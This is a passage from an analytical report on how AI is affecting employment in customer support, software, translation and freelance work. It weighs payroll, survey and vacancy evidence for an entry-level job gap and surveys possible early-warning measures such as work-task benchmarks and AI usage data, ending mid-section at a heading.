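When a company moves support from Ohio to Manila, American employment falls and Philippine employment rises, regardless of what AI can do. Suppose the company has 100 agents in each place and AI takes over the work of 30 of them. The company then cuts 60 jobs in Ohio and adds 30 in Manila. AI eliminated 30 jobs overall, but it would appear to have eliminated 60 in American data and created 30 in Philippine data.

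Official US job counts can't distinguish support jobs that moved abroad from jobs that disappeared, and neither can the payroll records in which young support workers have lost ground. A global count largely avoids this problem because a job that moves between countries stays in the total. Offshoring can explain why the decline in Revelio Labs' data began in rich countries, but it can't by itself explain why the worldwide total fell, unless the offshore teams needed fewer people for the same work.

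AI may also encourage offshoring. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied made agents' English more fluent, and it helped agents in the Philippines more than those in the United States. If American customers notice less difference between agents in the two countries, a company has less reason to pay American wages. The tool could then replace American agents while helping those in the Philippines, and a later version could replace both.

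### Which support work AI is replacing

For simple chat requests, such as tracking an order, the evidence suggests that AI replaces workers, with no earlier phase observed in which it helped them. AI already resolves many of these requests alone, and Alibaba's experiment suggests that using it to help human agents with them saves very little time. This evidence is indirect, because companies more readily publish how many conversations AI handles than how many chat agents they employ.

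The same conclusion applies tentatively to call-centre work as a whole, because the evidence is mainly one private company's headcounts. Employment grew until late 2023, and early assistants may have contributed, but nobody seems to have measured this. Community management, the closest freelance category that Qiao and colleagues studied, gained work after ChatGPT's release, but it also includes tasks such as tagging, so it can't show whether assistants increased call-centre employment.

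AI has had no visible effect on demand for technical support workers, despite strong evidence that it makes them faster. Revelio Labs counts technical support among the better-paid jobs still growing in middle-income countries. If AI had caused this growth, for instance by leaving people with more of the difficult cases, it would be a complement phase. Few call-centre workers have benefited from the growth so far. Of those who change jobs, only 10.8 percent move into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

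Philippine outsourcing also shows no clear effect of AI. Its job growth began years before AI was introduced, so we can't tell from it whether AI added jobs or slowed their increase. Separate counts of chat, phone and back-office workers would help answer that question. Klarna's plans to have human agents serve VIP customers suggest lasting demand for those agents, but there is no count of the jobs involved, and a service reserved for the best customers may not need many people.

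## Whether the youngest workers are hit first

Support departments have shrunk largely because companies did not replace people who left. If other employers respond to AI in the same way, people looking for their first job will lose out first. The best-known evidence for this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The title compares beginners to the birds that miners took underground because gas harmed the birds before it harmed people. If the comparison is right, older workers may lose out later.

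### Payroll records up to June 2026

The records come from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The main sample covers firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into five groups. They used the version of the scores that gives half credit for tasks that need extra software.

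Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, a shortfall called the entry-level gap. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. There is also no sign of economy-wide job losses, since employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

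Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Some of that growth may be young people who couldn't find an exposed job and took a less exposed one instead. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the others. If they accounted for all of the growth, the loss would be 11 percent rather than 19.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large where exposure was highest as where it was lowest. Base pay hardly diverged, and starting salaries for young recruits show no clear relationship with exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed jobs.

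### How the estimate changed between versions

The headline figure was 13 percent in August 2025, 16 percent in November 2025 and 19 percent in August 2026. The first two figures measure something different from the third, so the three together don't show steady growth. The first two compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth inside the same firm. Suppose a firm cuts its young staff from 100 to 80 in the most exposed jobs and from 100 to 90 in the least exposed. The firm-level controls remove the smaller cut as an effect of the firm's general troubles, which leaves a relative fall of 11 percent, because 80 is 11 percent less than 90.

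| Version | Data up to | Comparison | Shortfall for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | July 2025 | Simple gap | 15% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple gap | 19% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Within firms, nearly all firms | 7% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Within firms, August 2025 rules for including firms | 5%, not significant |

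The simple gap has widened, while the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth has shrunk by half or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the smaller estimate to better matching of job titles to occupations and a new way of filling in missing titles. The within-firm estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up better, at 11 to 12 percent. But if exposure to AI is the cause, it is odd that these occupations lose more than the most exposed ones.

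Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample. The 2026 version fills in the worker's last known occupation or, if there is none, the next one recorded. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent with this step and by 8 percent without it. Employment in the least exposed occupations grew either way, so the gap appears with either method. But at the end of the data there are no later records to use, so the method may miss some recent beginners whom it would have counted in 2022.

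The researchers' wording has also become more cautious. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) presented evidence that AI was beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact" on beginners. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added that the within-firm decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Their August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, calls the findings descriptive and acknowledges legitimate questions about how far they apply outside ADP's sample.

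The American Community Survey, a government survey of households, gives some reason for that doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows employment of young workers growing 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. In the ADP sample, the gap over the same period was 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. Revised population estimates explain part of the disagreement. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms and leaves out any that opened or closed during the period. The ADP gap is therefore most believable for office-based industries and shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

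### Software developers and support workers

The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025, according to the November 2025 version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, still showed large losses for this group in October 2026. Slightly older developers had modest losses, and employment grew in the oldest groups. Customer service representatives followed a similar pattern, with noticeable losses up to age 30 and growth above it. Both jobs are among the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, where employment of young workers fell by 12 percent overall.

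Independent data can't confirm these trends for individual occupations. The monthly Current Population Survey reaches only 23 to 48 developers and 30 to 63 customer service representatives in this age group, and its estimates often change by a fifth or more from one month to the next.

The growth among older support workers is surprising, because Revelio Labs found that call-centre headcount fell worldwide. Both findings can be true, since ADP's sample covers American employees of firms that survived the whole period. But given the growth among older workers, the losses among young ones don't establish that AI has reduced American companies' overall demand for support workers. The same applies to developers, because an employer that replaces two beginners with one experienced developer may be spending as much on programmers as before.

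### Where AI automates and where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether the type of AI use matters. They used data from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude sorts millions of its own conversations by task and by how the user worked with it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, or only passes error messages back until the code runs. It counts as augmentation if the user improves a draft together with Claude, asks for an explanation or asks Claude to check finished work.

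They then included automation, augmentation and overall use in a single regression. For workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 2 for all older groups. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment among young workers, but it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Later releases of the index gave similar results.

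This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general slump to follow the way people use a chatbot. But the scores describe conversations, not employers' decisions. A developer telling Claude to write a function counts as automation, even if the time saved makes that developer more valuable. Registered nurses and general maintenance workers have high augmentation scores, though demand for both probably depends very little on Claude. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results after leaving out occupations that hardly use Claude.

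### Textbook knowledge and experience

One explanation for the age pattern is that language models learn from text, so they are best at what people can write down. A new graduate mostly offers this kind of knowledge. An experienced colleague also knows things they may never have written down, such as which client will object to a plan or which old code should not be changed. AI would then replace the beginner's contribution first and make the experienced worker more productive. Employers also have simpler reasons to cut beginners' jobs first, since not hiring someone is easier than dismissing someone, and a trainee may leave for a competitor once trained.

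To test the first idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they depend on formal, documented knowledge and, separately, on experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on documented knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that rely on experience. The result for young workers is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of workers with a degree. That is unsurprising, because the instructions to the model defined documented knowledge partly as what people learn through formal education. The test therefore can't show whether the slower growth comes from AI's strength in textbook knowledge or from some other problem affecting graduates' jobs.

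*Generative AI at Work* complicates the explanation, because beginners gained the most from AI in its customer support experiment. Both accounts can be right if what matters is whether AI advises beginners or takes over their cases. Experience may also protect workers only for a while, since the AI assistant in that experiment learned from records of the best agents' chats.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

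Critics have offered other causes. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Apollo economist Torsten Slok blames a labour market in which employers hire and dismiss few people. Erik Brynjolfsson replied to the critics that whatever the cause is, it is not going away.

The table shows how much lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The figures come from the smaller sample of firms with records since 2018.

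| Adjustment for differences between occupations | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points (weak) |
| All three | 8 points (unclear) |

The interest-rate adjustment doesn't rule out higher rates as an explanation. It relies on how employment responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, and it doesn't measure young workers separately, so it could miss a slump in office jobs after the unusually fast rate rises of 2022.

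Over-hiring explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Compared with the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, so over-hiring at technology companies can't fully explain the decline.

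Education is the strongest rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap. If AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduates' job prospects are worsening for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. The evidence from separate groups of occupations is mixed. In occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference, which suggests a general problem with graduate jobs. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed shrank and the least exposed grew, which fits an effect of AI better. But the exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers and file clerks, whose work older software may also be reducing.

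Researchers still disagree about whether AI or remote work better explains the falling share of juniors among new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that AI exposure no longer explained the fall once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's data and got the opposite result. In their results, though, about two fifths of the decline linked to AI between 2019 and 2025 had already happened by 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year.

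Recent figures are mixed on whether AI is responsible. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of young women shrank by 5.4 percent over the past year in the most exposed fifth, but also by 3.6 percent in the least exposed. Most of that decline must have a cause that affects both groups. But young workers in the most exposed fifth lost the most ground in the states that use Claude most. One would expect this if AI is responsible, although those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

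### Near-zero effects in Denmark

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers and customer support specialists (FlowingData, 2025). It ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent and found that chatbots saved workers about 3 percent of their time. An updated version rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years and also finds no effects in early-career jobs.

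Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested in 2025 that differences in labour-market institutions, measures of AI adoption or statistical methods might explain the conflict. In 2026 they also objected to studies that compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so if growing firms are more likely to adopt it, their growth can hide job losses. AI may also affect firms that don't use it, for example by helping competitors take their customers.

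The two findings are also closer in size than they seem. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of workers in the American sample, so a 19 percent shortfall among them would equal only about 1.4 percent of all jobs. A study that rules out only effects above 2 percent could miss an average effect that small. But this doesn't explain why the Danish study found no effect in early-career jobs. A comparison of individual workers would miss people who were never hired, but the study also looked at whole workplaces and found no effect there either.

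*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) still finds no effect on earnings or hours, even though most employers in exposed occupations have adopted chatbots and many workers have new tasks related to AI. Chicago Booth's summary of the paper concludes that technology reorganises work well before pay and hours change. That may be right, but these results would look the same if pay and hours never changed.

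### Missing jobs and vacancies for experienced workers

American white-collar employment as a whole has stopped growing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the missing workers were never hired.

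More than half of the 1.5 million are therefore jobs that the old trend predicted but never existed. The result is sensitive to that trend, because growth only about 0.65 percentage points a year slower since 2019 would produce the whole shortfall. The researchers say interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The shift away from beginners is fairly small too. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026.

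Vacancies in France give further reason to doubt that only beginners are affected. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs that compares occupations within the same sector, using vacancies registered with the public employment service. By the third quarter of 2026, vacancies had grown 12.4 percent less since ChatGPT's release for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI. This relationship first appeared in the third quarter of 2023.

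| Experience required | Slowdown in vacancies |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 14% |
| 1 to 2 years | 19.4% |
| 2 to 4 years | 14.1% |
| More than 4 years | 16% |

The differences between these rows are not statistically significant. The overall relationship with exposure is similar in Germany (10.8 percent) and Sweden (10.2 percent). The comparison within sectors removes the effect of downturns that hit a whole sector, but not of those that hit office jobs in every sector. *European Labour Market Trends* (2026) reports that postings were falling across occupations in Europe, most of all in jobs that people can do remotely, many of which are also exposed to AI.

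American job advertisements don't show that beginners are hit first either. Wang and colleagues found that the AI exposure of senior postings changed earlier than that of junior ones, mainly because employers began to advertise different senior jobs. For junior jobs, employers changed both which jobs they advertised and the tasks in them. These results concern the kind of work employers advertise, so the number of senior vacancies may not have fallen.

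### Whether the gap predicts wider losses

A fall in hiring at every level could produce both the French vacancy figures and the American payroll figures, because the size of the youngest group depends most on new hires. Suppose an occupation has 100 beginners and 100 experienced workers. In a normal year, 50 beginners leave or become too old for the group, 10 experienced workers leave, and employers replace them all. If hiring falls by 16 percent at both levels, employers hire 42 beginners and about 8 experienced workers. After a year, the number of beginners has fallen by 8 percent and the number of experienced workers by less than 2 percent.

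Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general hiring slowdown could hurt young people in exposed jobs more, because these jobs often require a degree and so more people enter them at 22 or later. They reply that a similar gap exists in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This is a good argument against a slowdown that affects all occupations equally, but a weaker one against a slowdown that affects exposed occupations at every age, which the French data suggest.

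If AI is gradually learning to do the work of more experienced people, the gap should spread to older workers. The Stanford dashboard shows faint signs of this, with a weaker version of the pattern up to age 34. But the gap would spread anyway as the missing beginners get older. If employers hired fewer 24-year-olds in 2023, there would be fewer 27-year-olds in those jobs in 2026, even if AI had become no better at the work 27-year-olds do. Falling recruitment of people with five or ten years' experience would be better evidence. The clearest sign of that so far is the French indicator, which can't isolate AI as the cause.

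The entry-level gap is therefore better evidence of who bears a hiring slowdown than of how far the slowdown will go. AI probably contributes to the gap, which is linked to automation and kept widening after interest rates peaked. But the education adjustment and the within-firm estimates leave AI's share anywhere from very little to most of the gap. The gap also does not show that an occupation has passed its inflection point. Total employment in the most exposed fifth was still growing in June 2026, and these records do not show that earlier AI had raised demand for the young workers whom employers now hire less often.

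## Measurements that could give early warning

Employment is one of the last things to change when AI replaces workers. First AI becomes able to do the task. Customers then begin to use it without a worker and place fewer orders, so employers and agencies hire fewer people. Eventually the number of people in the occupation falls. Each step can be measured, and measurements of the early steps might be leading indicators, meaning that they change before employment does. The delays in the table are approximate.

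| Step | Measurement | Who has the data | Delay | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Tests on whole paid jobs | Test organisations, AI companies | Weeks to months after a release | Clients may not switch even if AI passes |
| Customers use AI without a worker | Share of AI use that hands over a whole task | AI companies | Several months | Doesn't show whether a client or a worker is asking |
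| | Share of output with no human or only post-editing | Agencies, industry bodies | Up to a year | Leaves out clients who have left the agencies |
| | Contracts priced per resolved case | Software vendors and their customers | Short, but rarely public | Vendors can define "resolved" differently |
| Orders fall | Freelance job posts | Platforms and firms that track them | Days | A platform can lose clients for other reasons |
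| Hiring falls | Vacancies for beginners | Job sites, employment services | Days to weeks | Some vacancies never lead to a hire |
| Headcount falls | Payroll records | Payroll companies | One to two months | Leave out the self-employed |
| | Layoff notices that name AI | Employers, state governments | Often ahead of the layoffs | Employers choose whether to name AI |

The early steps give more warning but also more false alarms, because clients may not trust the AI, or lower prices may bring in enough new orders to replace those lost to AI. The steps can also happen out of order, since an employer that expects too much of AI may stop hiring before the AI can do the work.

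### Tests on whole paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can finish a real freelance project to a standard a client would accept. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, design and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with a professional's version, and the AI passes if its version is at least as good.

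When the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the test, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of the increase may be because the newer models ran in better agent software and had a second AI agent criticise their drafts.

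Clients also care about the cost of each acceptable project. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If all 240 attempts used the full amount, they would cost $36,000 and produce 38 acceptable projects, at about $950 each, which is more than the professionals' average price. At this budget, AI would become cheaper once more than about 26 percent of its projects were acceptable, not counting the time clients spend checking the results. Clients would probably start using AI earlier in fields where it usually succeeds, but the test has only about ten projects per field, too few to identify those fields reliably.

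OpenAI's GDPval test produces much higher scores. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert ranks the AI's version against a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9 percent of tasks. The same model passed only 6.3 percent of Remote Labor Index projects, which include 3D models and videos that require professional software AI agents still operate badly. We therefore can't predict when clients will leave from the level of either score, though its growth may help.

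GDPval also has little room left to show progress, since GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by only 1.9 percentage points. A company can also stop publishing its scores. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Both tests leave out part of the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) expects progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but warns that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole profession. On a real project, a designer may spend days finding out what the client wants, whereas the test provides a finished brief.

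Grading by AI would give earlier warning because it is faster, but it isn't reliable yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older models. The grader then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could show that a new model is better, but not how much of the work the model can do.

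Tests are most useful if AI improves gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps. It used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. Gradual progress can still lead to sudden job losses. In the O-ring model, firms wait until automating several tasks at once is profitable.

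### Using AI without a worker

AI companies have records of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic calculates a measure it calls "observed exposure" by combining the records in its Economic Index with a list of tasks that language models could speed up. A task counts if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use, where people hand over the whole task, gets full weight, and collaborative use gets half. Tasks that take up more of the working day also get more weight.

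Suppose support workers spend half their time answering messages, 30 percent researching problems and 20 percent on phone calls. If people hand the messages over to Claude, do the research together with it and never use it for calls, the messages count in full, the research counts half and the calls don't count. Observed exposure is then 50 + 15 + 0 = 65 percent. In Anthropic's data, computer programmers had the highest score, 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives.

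This measure's main fault is that it doesn't show whether AI replaced anybody. "Translate this document" counts as automated whether it comes from a client who would otherwise have hired a translator or from a translator who will correct the result. A low share of use doesn't show that workers are safe, either. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that the tasks of translators and interpreters made up only 0.71 percent of Claude use, and that most of this was review and support. Translators were already losing freelance work by then, and their clients could have been using Google Translate or ChatGPT instead of Claude.

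Anthropic (2026) also rates how much Claude decides by itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations get some of the lowest ratings because the original text largely determines the output. The rating measures how much freedom the task leaves, so it can be low even when no human translator is involved.

Changes in products and methods can also move the figures. For a typical blog post, users exchange 13 rounds of messages with Claude in the chat app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, but send a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Data from one product could therefore miss a move towards delegation in another. PPC Land describes a sharp fall in automation among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic calls some of its usage measures a leading indicator, but in mid-November 2026 the data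 page of the Anthropic Economic Index was still dated 26 June.

A survey could ask customers what they have stopped buying. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 27 percent said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have to buy. Asking every quarter which services they avoided buying would come close to measuring replacement. The sample would have to be broader, since about 30 percent of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

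Translation agencies can record how much text they deliver with no human involvement and how much gets only post-editing. They should publish word counts as well as shares. Suppose an agency delivers 100 million words a year, 30 million of them by machine alone. The next year it delivers the same amount of each kind of work, plus 50 million machine-only words that nobody would have paid a person to translate. The machine-only share rises from 30 to 53 percent, although translators have as much work as before.

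In customer support, a vendor that charges for each case its AI resolves has to count those cases, and the company paying the bill has a reason to check the count. The price per case also matters, because a falling price gives more companies a reason to switch to AI. Suppose a human agent costs $12 an hour and resolves three cases an hour, or $4 per case, while the AI costs $1 per case. Even if a quarter of the AI's cases go back to an agent, the average cost is $2 per case. But most of these contracts are private, and vendors may define a resolved case differently.

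### Orders

Researchers can sometimes track freelance orders without a platform's help. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) gathered data on more than 1.8 million job posts on Freelancer.com over two years from January 2022. An indicator based on such posts could cover individual occupations and give results within days.

AI may affect small jobs first. 虎嗅网 reports that in early 2026 Upwork acknowledged AI's effect on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell from almost 15 percent of the total in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. Entry-level projects therefore fell by about 13 percent relative to the market, so most of the 29.3 percent drop wasn't specific to beginners.

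It would help to know why small contracts decline first. On the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on projects that take people longer, so small contracts may not be easier for it. Clients may instead try AI on small contracts first because they risk less money. In that case, larger contracts could follow as clients gain confidence, even if AI stopped improving. Small contracts may also include more translation and other routine text, and their decline would then be weak evidence about larger projects in other fields.

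Upwork (2025) calls freelance work a leading indicator for the wider labour market because businesses turn to freelancers first when they adapt. That is plausible, but Upwork has an interest in promoting its data. Freelance orders could also fall because clients give the work to their own employees, who can now do it with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, based on research with Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers for. Repeating that comparison every few months could show whether orders fall most in the kinds of work where ChatGPT use is growing.

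### Hiring and layoffs

Vacancies for beginners should fall before total employment does. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Official surveys can also track how many people start jobs, a measure that isn't distorted when young workers age out of their group. Using the US Current Population Survey, Anthropic estimated that since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 had started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent below that of 2022. It found no such drop among older workers. The result is barely statistically significant even for all exposed occupations together, so the survey is too small to give a warning for a single occupation.

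Companies have more detailed records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August, agents' interactive working hours were six times those of employees. Other companies could track the same ratio. But a growing company can hire as many junior staff as before even if their share of hiring falls, and an AI developer is not a typical employer.

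Layoff notices are a late signal, though they can still precede the job losses. US law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts job cuts by the reason the employer gives. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the firm's total of more than 100,000 cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026.

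That total could be too high because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. It could also be too low because companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of criticism. The count also leaves out hiring freezes, which were more common than forced reductions in Gartner's survey of support departments.

### Why pay and exposure are poor signals

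In the inflection-point model, the price of a freelance job falls both before and after the peak, so falling rates would give a false alarm while AI still helps workers. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employees' base pay has barely reacted so far, so anyone waiting for salaries to fall would have missed the entry-level gap.

Exposure rises as AI improves, whether AI is complementing workers or replacing them. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that even a highly exposed occupation can survive if, for instance, institutions need somebody to hold accountable. Forecasts of offshoring show that measures of vulnerability can mislead. Anthropic cites an estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

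Observed exposure is somewhat better because it tracks what people actually do with AI. It also agrees slightly with official job forecasts, though that is a much easier test than predicting job losses. Forecast job growth over ten years is 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure, while the older exposure scores show no such relationship.

### How job volume responds to each new model

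The most direct warning would be that each new AI model adds less work to an occupation than the one before. In the inflection-point model, the gain from a small improvement in AI shrinks to zero at the peak and then becomes a loss. The table uses the earlier four-freelancer example and assumes each release adds ten percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

| Release | Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer | Change since previous release |
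|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 12.00 | |
| First | 10% | 12.68 | +0.68 |
| Second | 20% | 13.12 | +0.44 |
| Third | 30% | 13.32 | +0.20 |
| Fourth | 40% | 13.28 | −0.04 |
| Fifth | 50% | 13.00 | −0.28 |

After the third release, freelancers have more work than ever, but that release added less than a third as much work as the first. Extrapolating the shrinking gains would predict the small loss that follows the fourth release. The number of jobs alone would give no warning before that loss.

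Real releases improve AI by different amounts, so the calculation has to divide the change in jobs by the size of the improvement. If the second release took AI straight from 10 to 30 percent of tasks, it would add 0.64 jobs, almost as many as the first. But the gain per ten points of improvement would have fallen by about half, from 0.68 to 0.32. Tests on paid projects could measure the improvement if they included enough projects from the occupation.

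Qiao and colleagues' results for two releases show how easily this indicator could mislead. All ten markets that gained jobs after ChatGPT gained less after GPT-4 or lost work, including photography, where language models can do very little. Something besides AI probably reduced the gains, perhaps a change in demand for construction designers, the comparison group. Web developers gained about 6 percent more jobs after ChatGPT and almost none after GPT-4, which looks like a timely warning because web development posts later declined. Using several comparison occupations would make such a false alarm less likely.

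AI companies now release models so often that clients may still be reacting to one when the next comes out. Researchers could instead compare each quarter's change in jobs with that quarter's improvement in test scores. They would also need data on AI use to tell an occupation near its peak from one where hardly anybody uses AI.

Some occupations may not decline gradually enough to give a warning, so a growing benefit from AI does not prove that an occupation is safe. If clients turn to AI along the S-shaped curve from the earlier example, the first release adds 0.46 jobs per freelancer and the second removes 0.11. In the O-ring example, workers become much more valuable shortly before machines can take over the last task.

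### What existing monitors would miss

American translators are a useful test of the existing monitors, because their recent job losses fell entirely on the self-employed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard would have missed these losses. It covers more than 730 occupations and appears monthly, but it uses payroll records, which leave out freelancers. It also can't show jobs lost when a translation agency closes, or jobs created by a new one. The dashboard tracks customer support departments better, since most of their workers are employees.

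The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the mix of occupations changes in the Current Population Survey. According to Anthropic's summary, the lab argues that any important restructuring by AI should change that mix, and that the changes so far have been unremarkable. The survey includes the self-employed, but translators and interpreters hold only about 0.05 percent of US jobs, so the overall mix would barely change even if all of them lost their work.

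Anthropic's monitor compares unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. It could detect a difference of about one percentage point, or roughly 370,000 people, which is five times the number of translators and interpreters in the country. It would detect a severe white-collar recession, but not the decline of a single small occupation.

Challenger's count would miss the translators too, because a client who stops sending them work doesn't announce a layoff. The Center for AI Safety's AI Wage Loss Dashboard would also miss them, because it combines AI-attributed job cuts with average salaries to estimate the cost per person in each state. Freelance job posts would have given the clearest signal, but no official body publishes them.

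### Making employers report

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers on its mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed to the job losses. By that summer, none had said it did. The notices cover only large layoffs, and employers have little to gain from answering yes.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, goes further. If passed, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for that reason.

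Including unfilled positions would close the largest gap in the layoff counts. But employers would still have to judge whether AI was the cause, and a manager who leaves a post empty during a slump may not know. Freelancers would still not be counted unless companies reported what they spend on them. Companies could more reliably report figures that don't require them to judge the cause, such as hires and departures by occupation, spending on freelancers, and the number of cases or texts that AI handled alone. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect by comparing companies and occupations.

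## Combining the measurements and testing the warning

A fall in freelance orders or entry-level vacancies can serve as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand how large a fall matters, what it should predict and who will act on it. Otherwise, almost any fall can look like an early sign in hindsight.

### Defining the event

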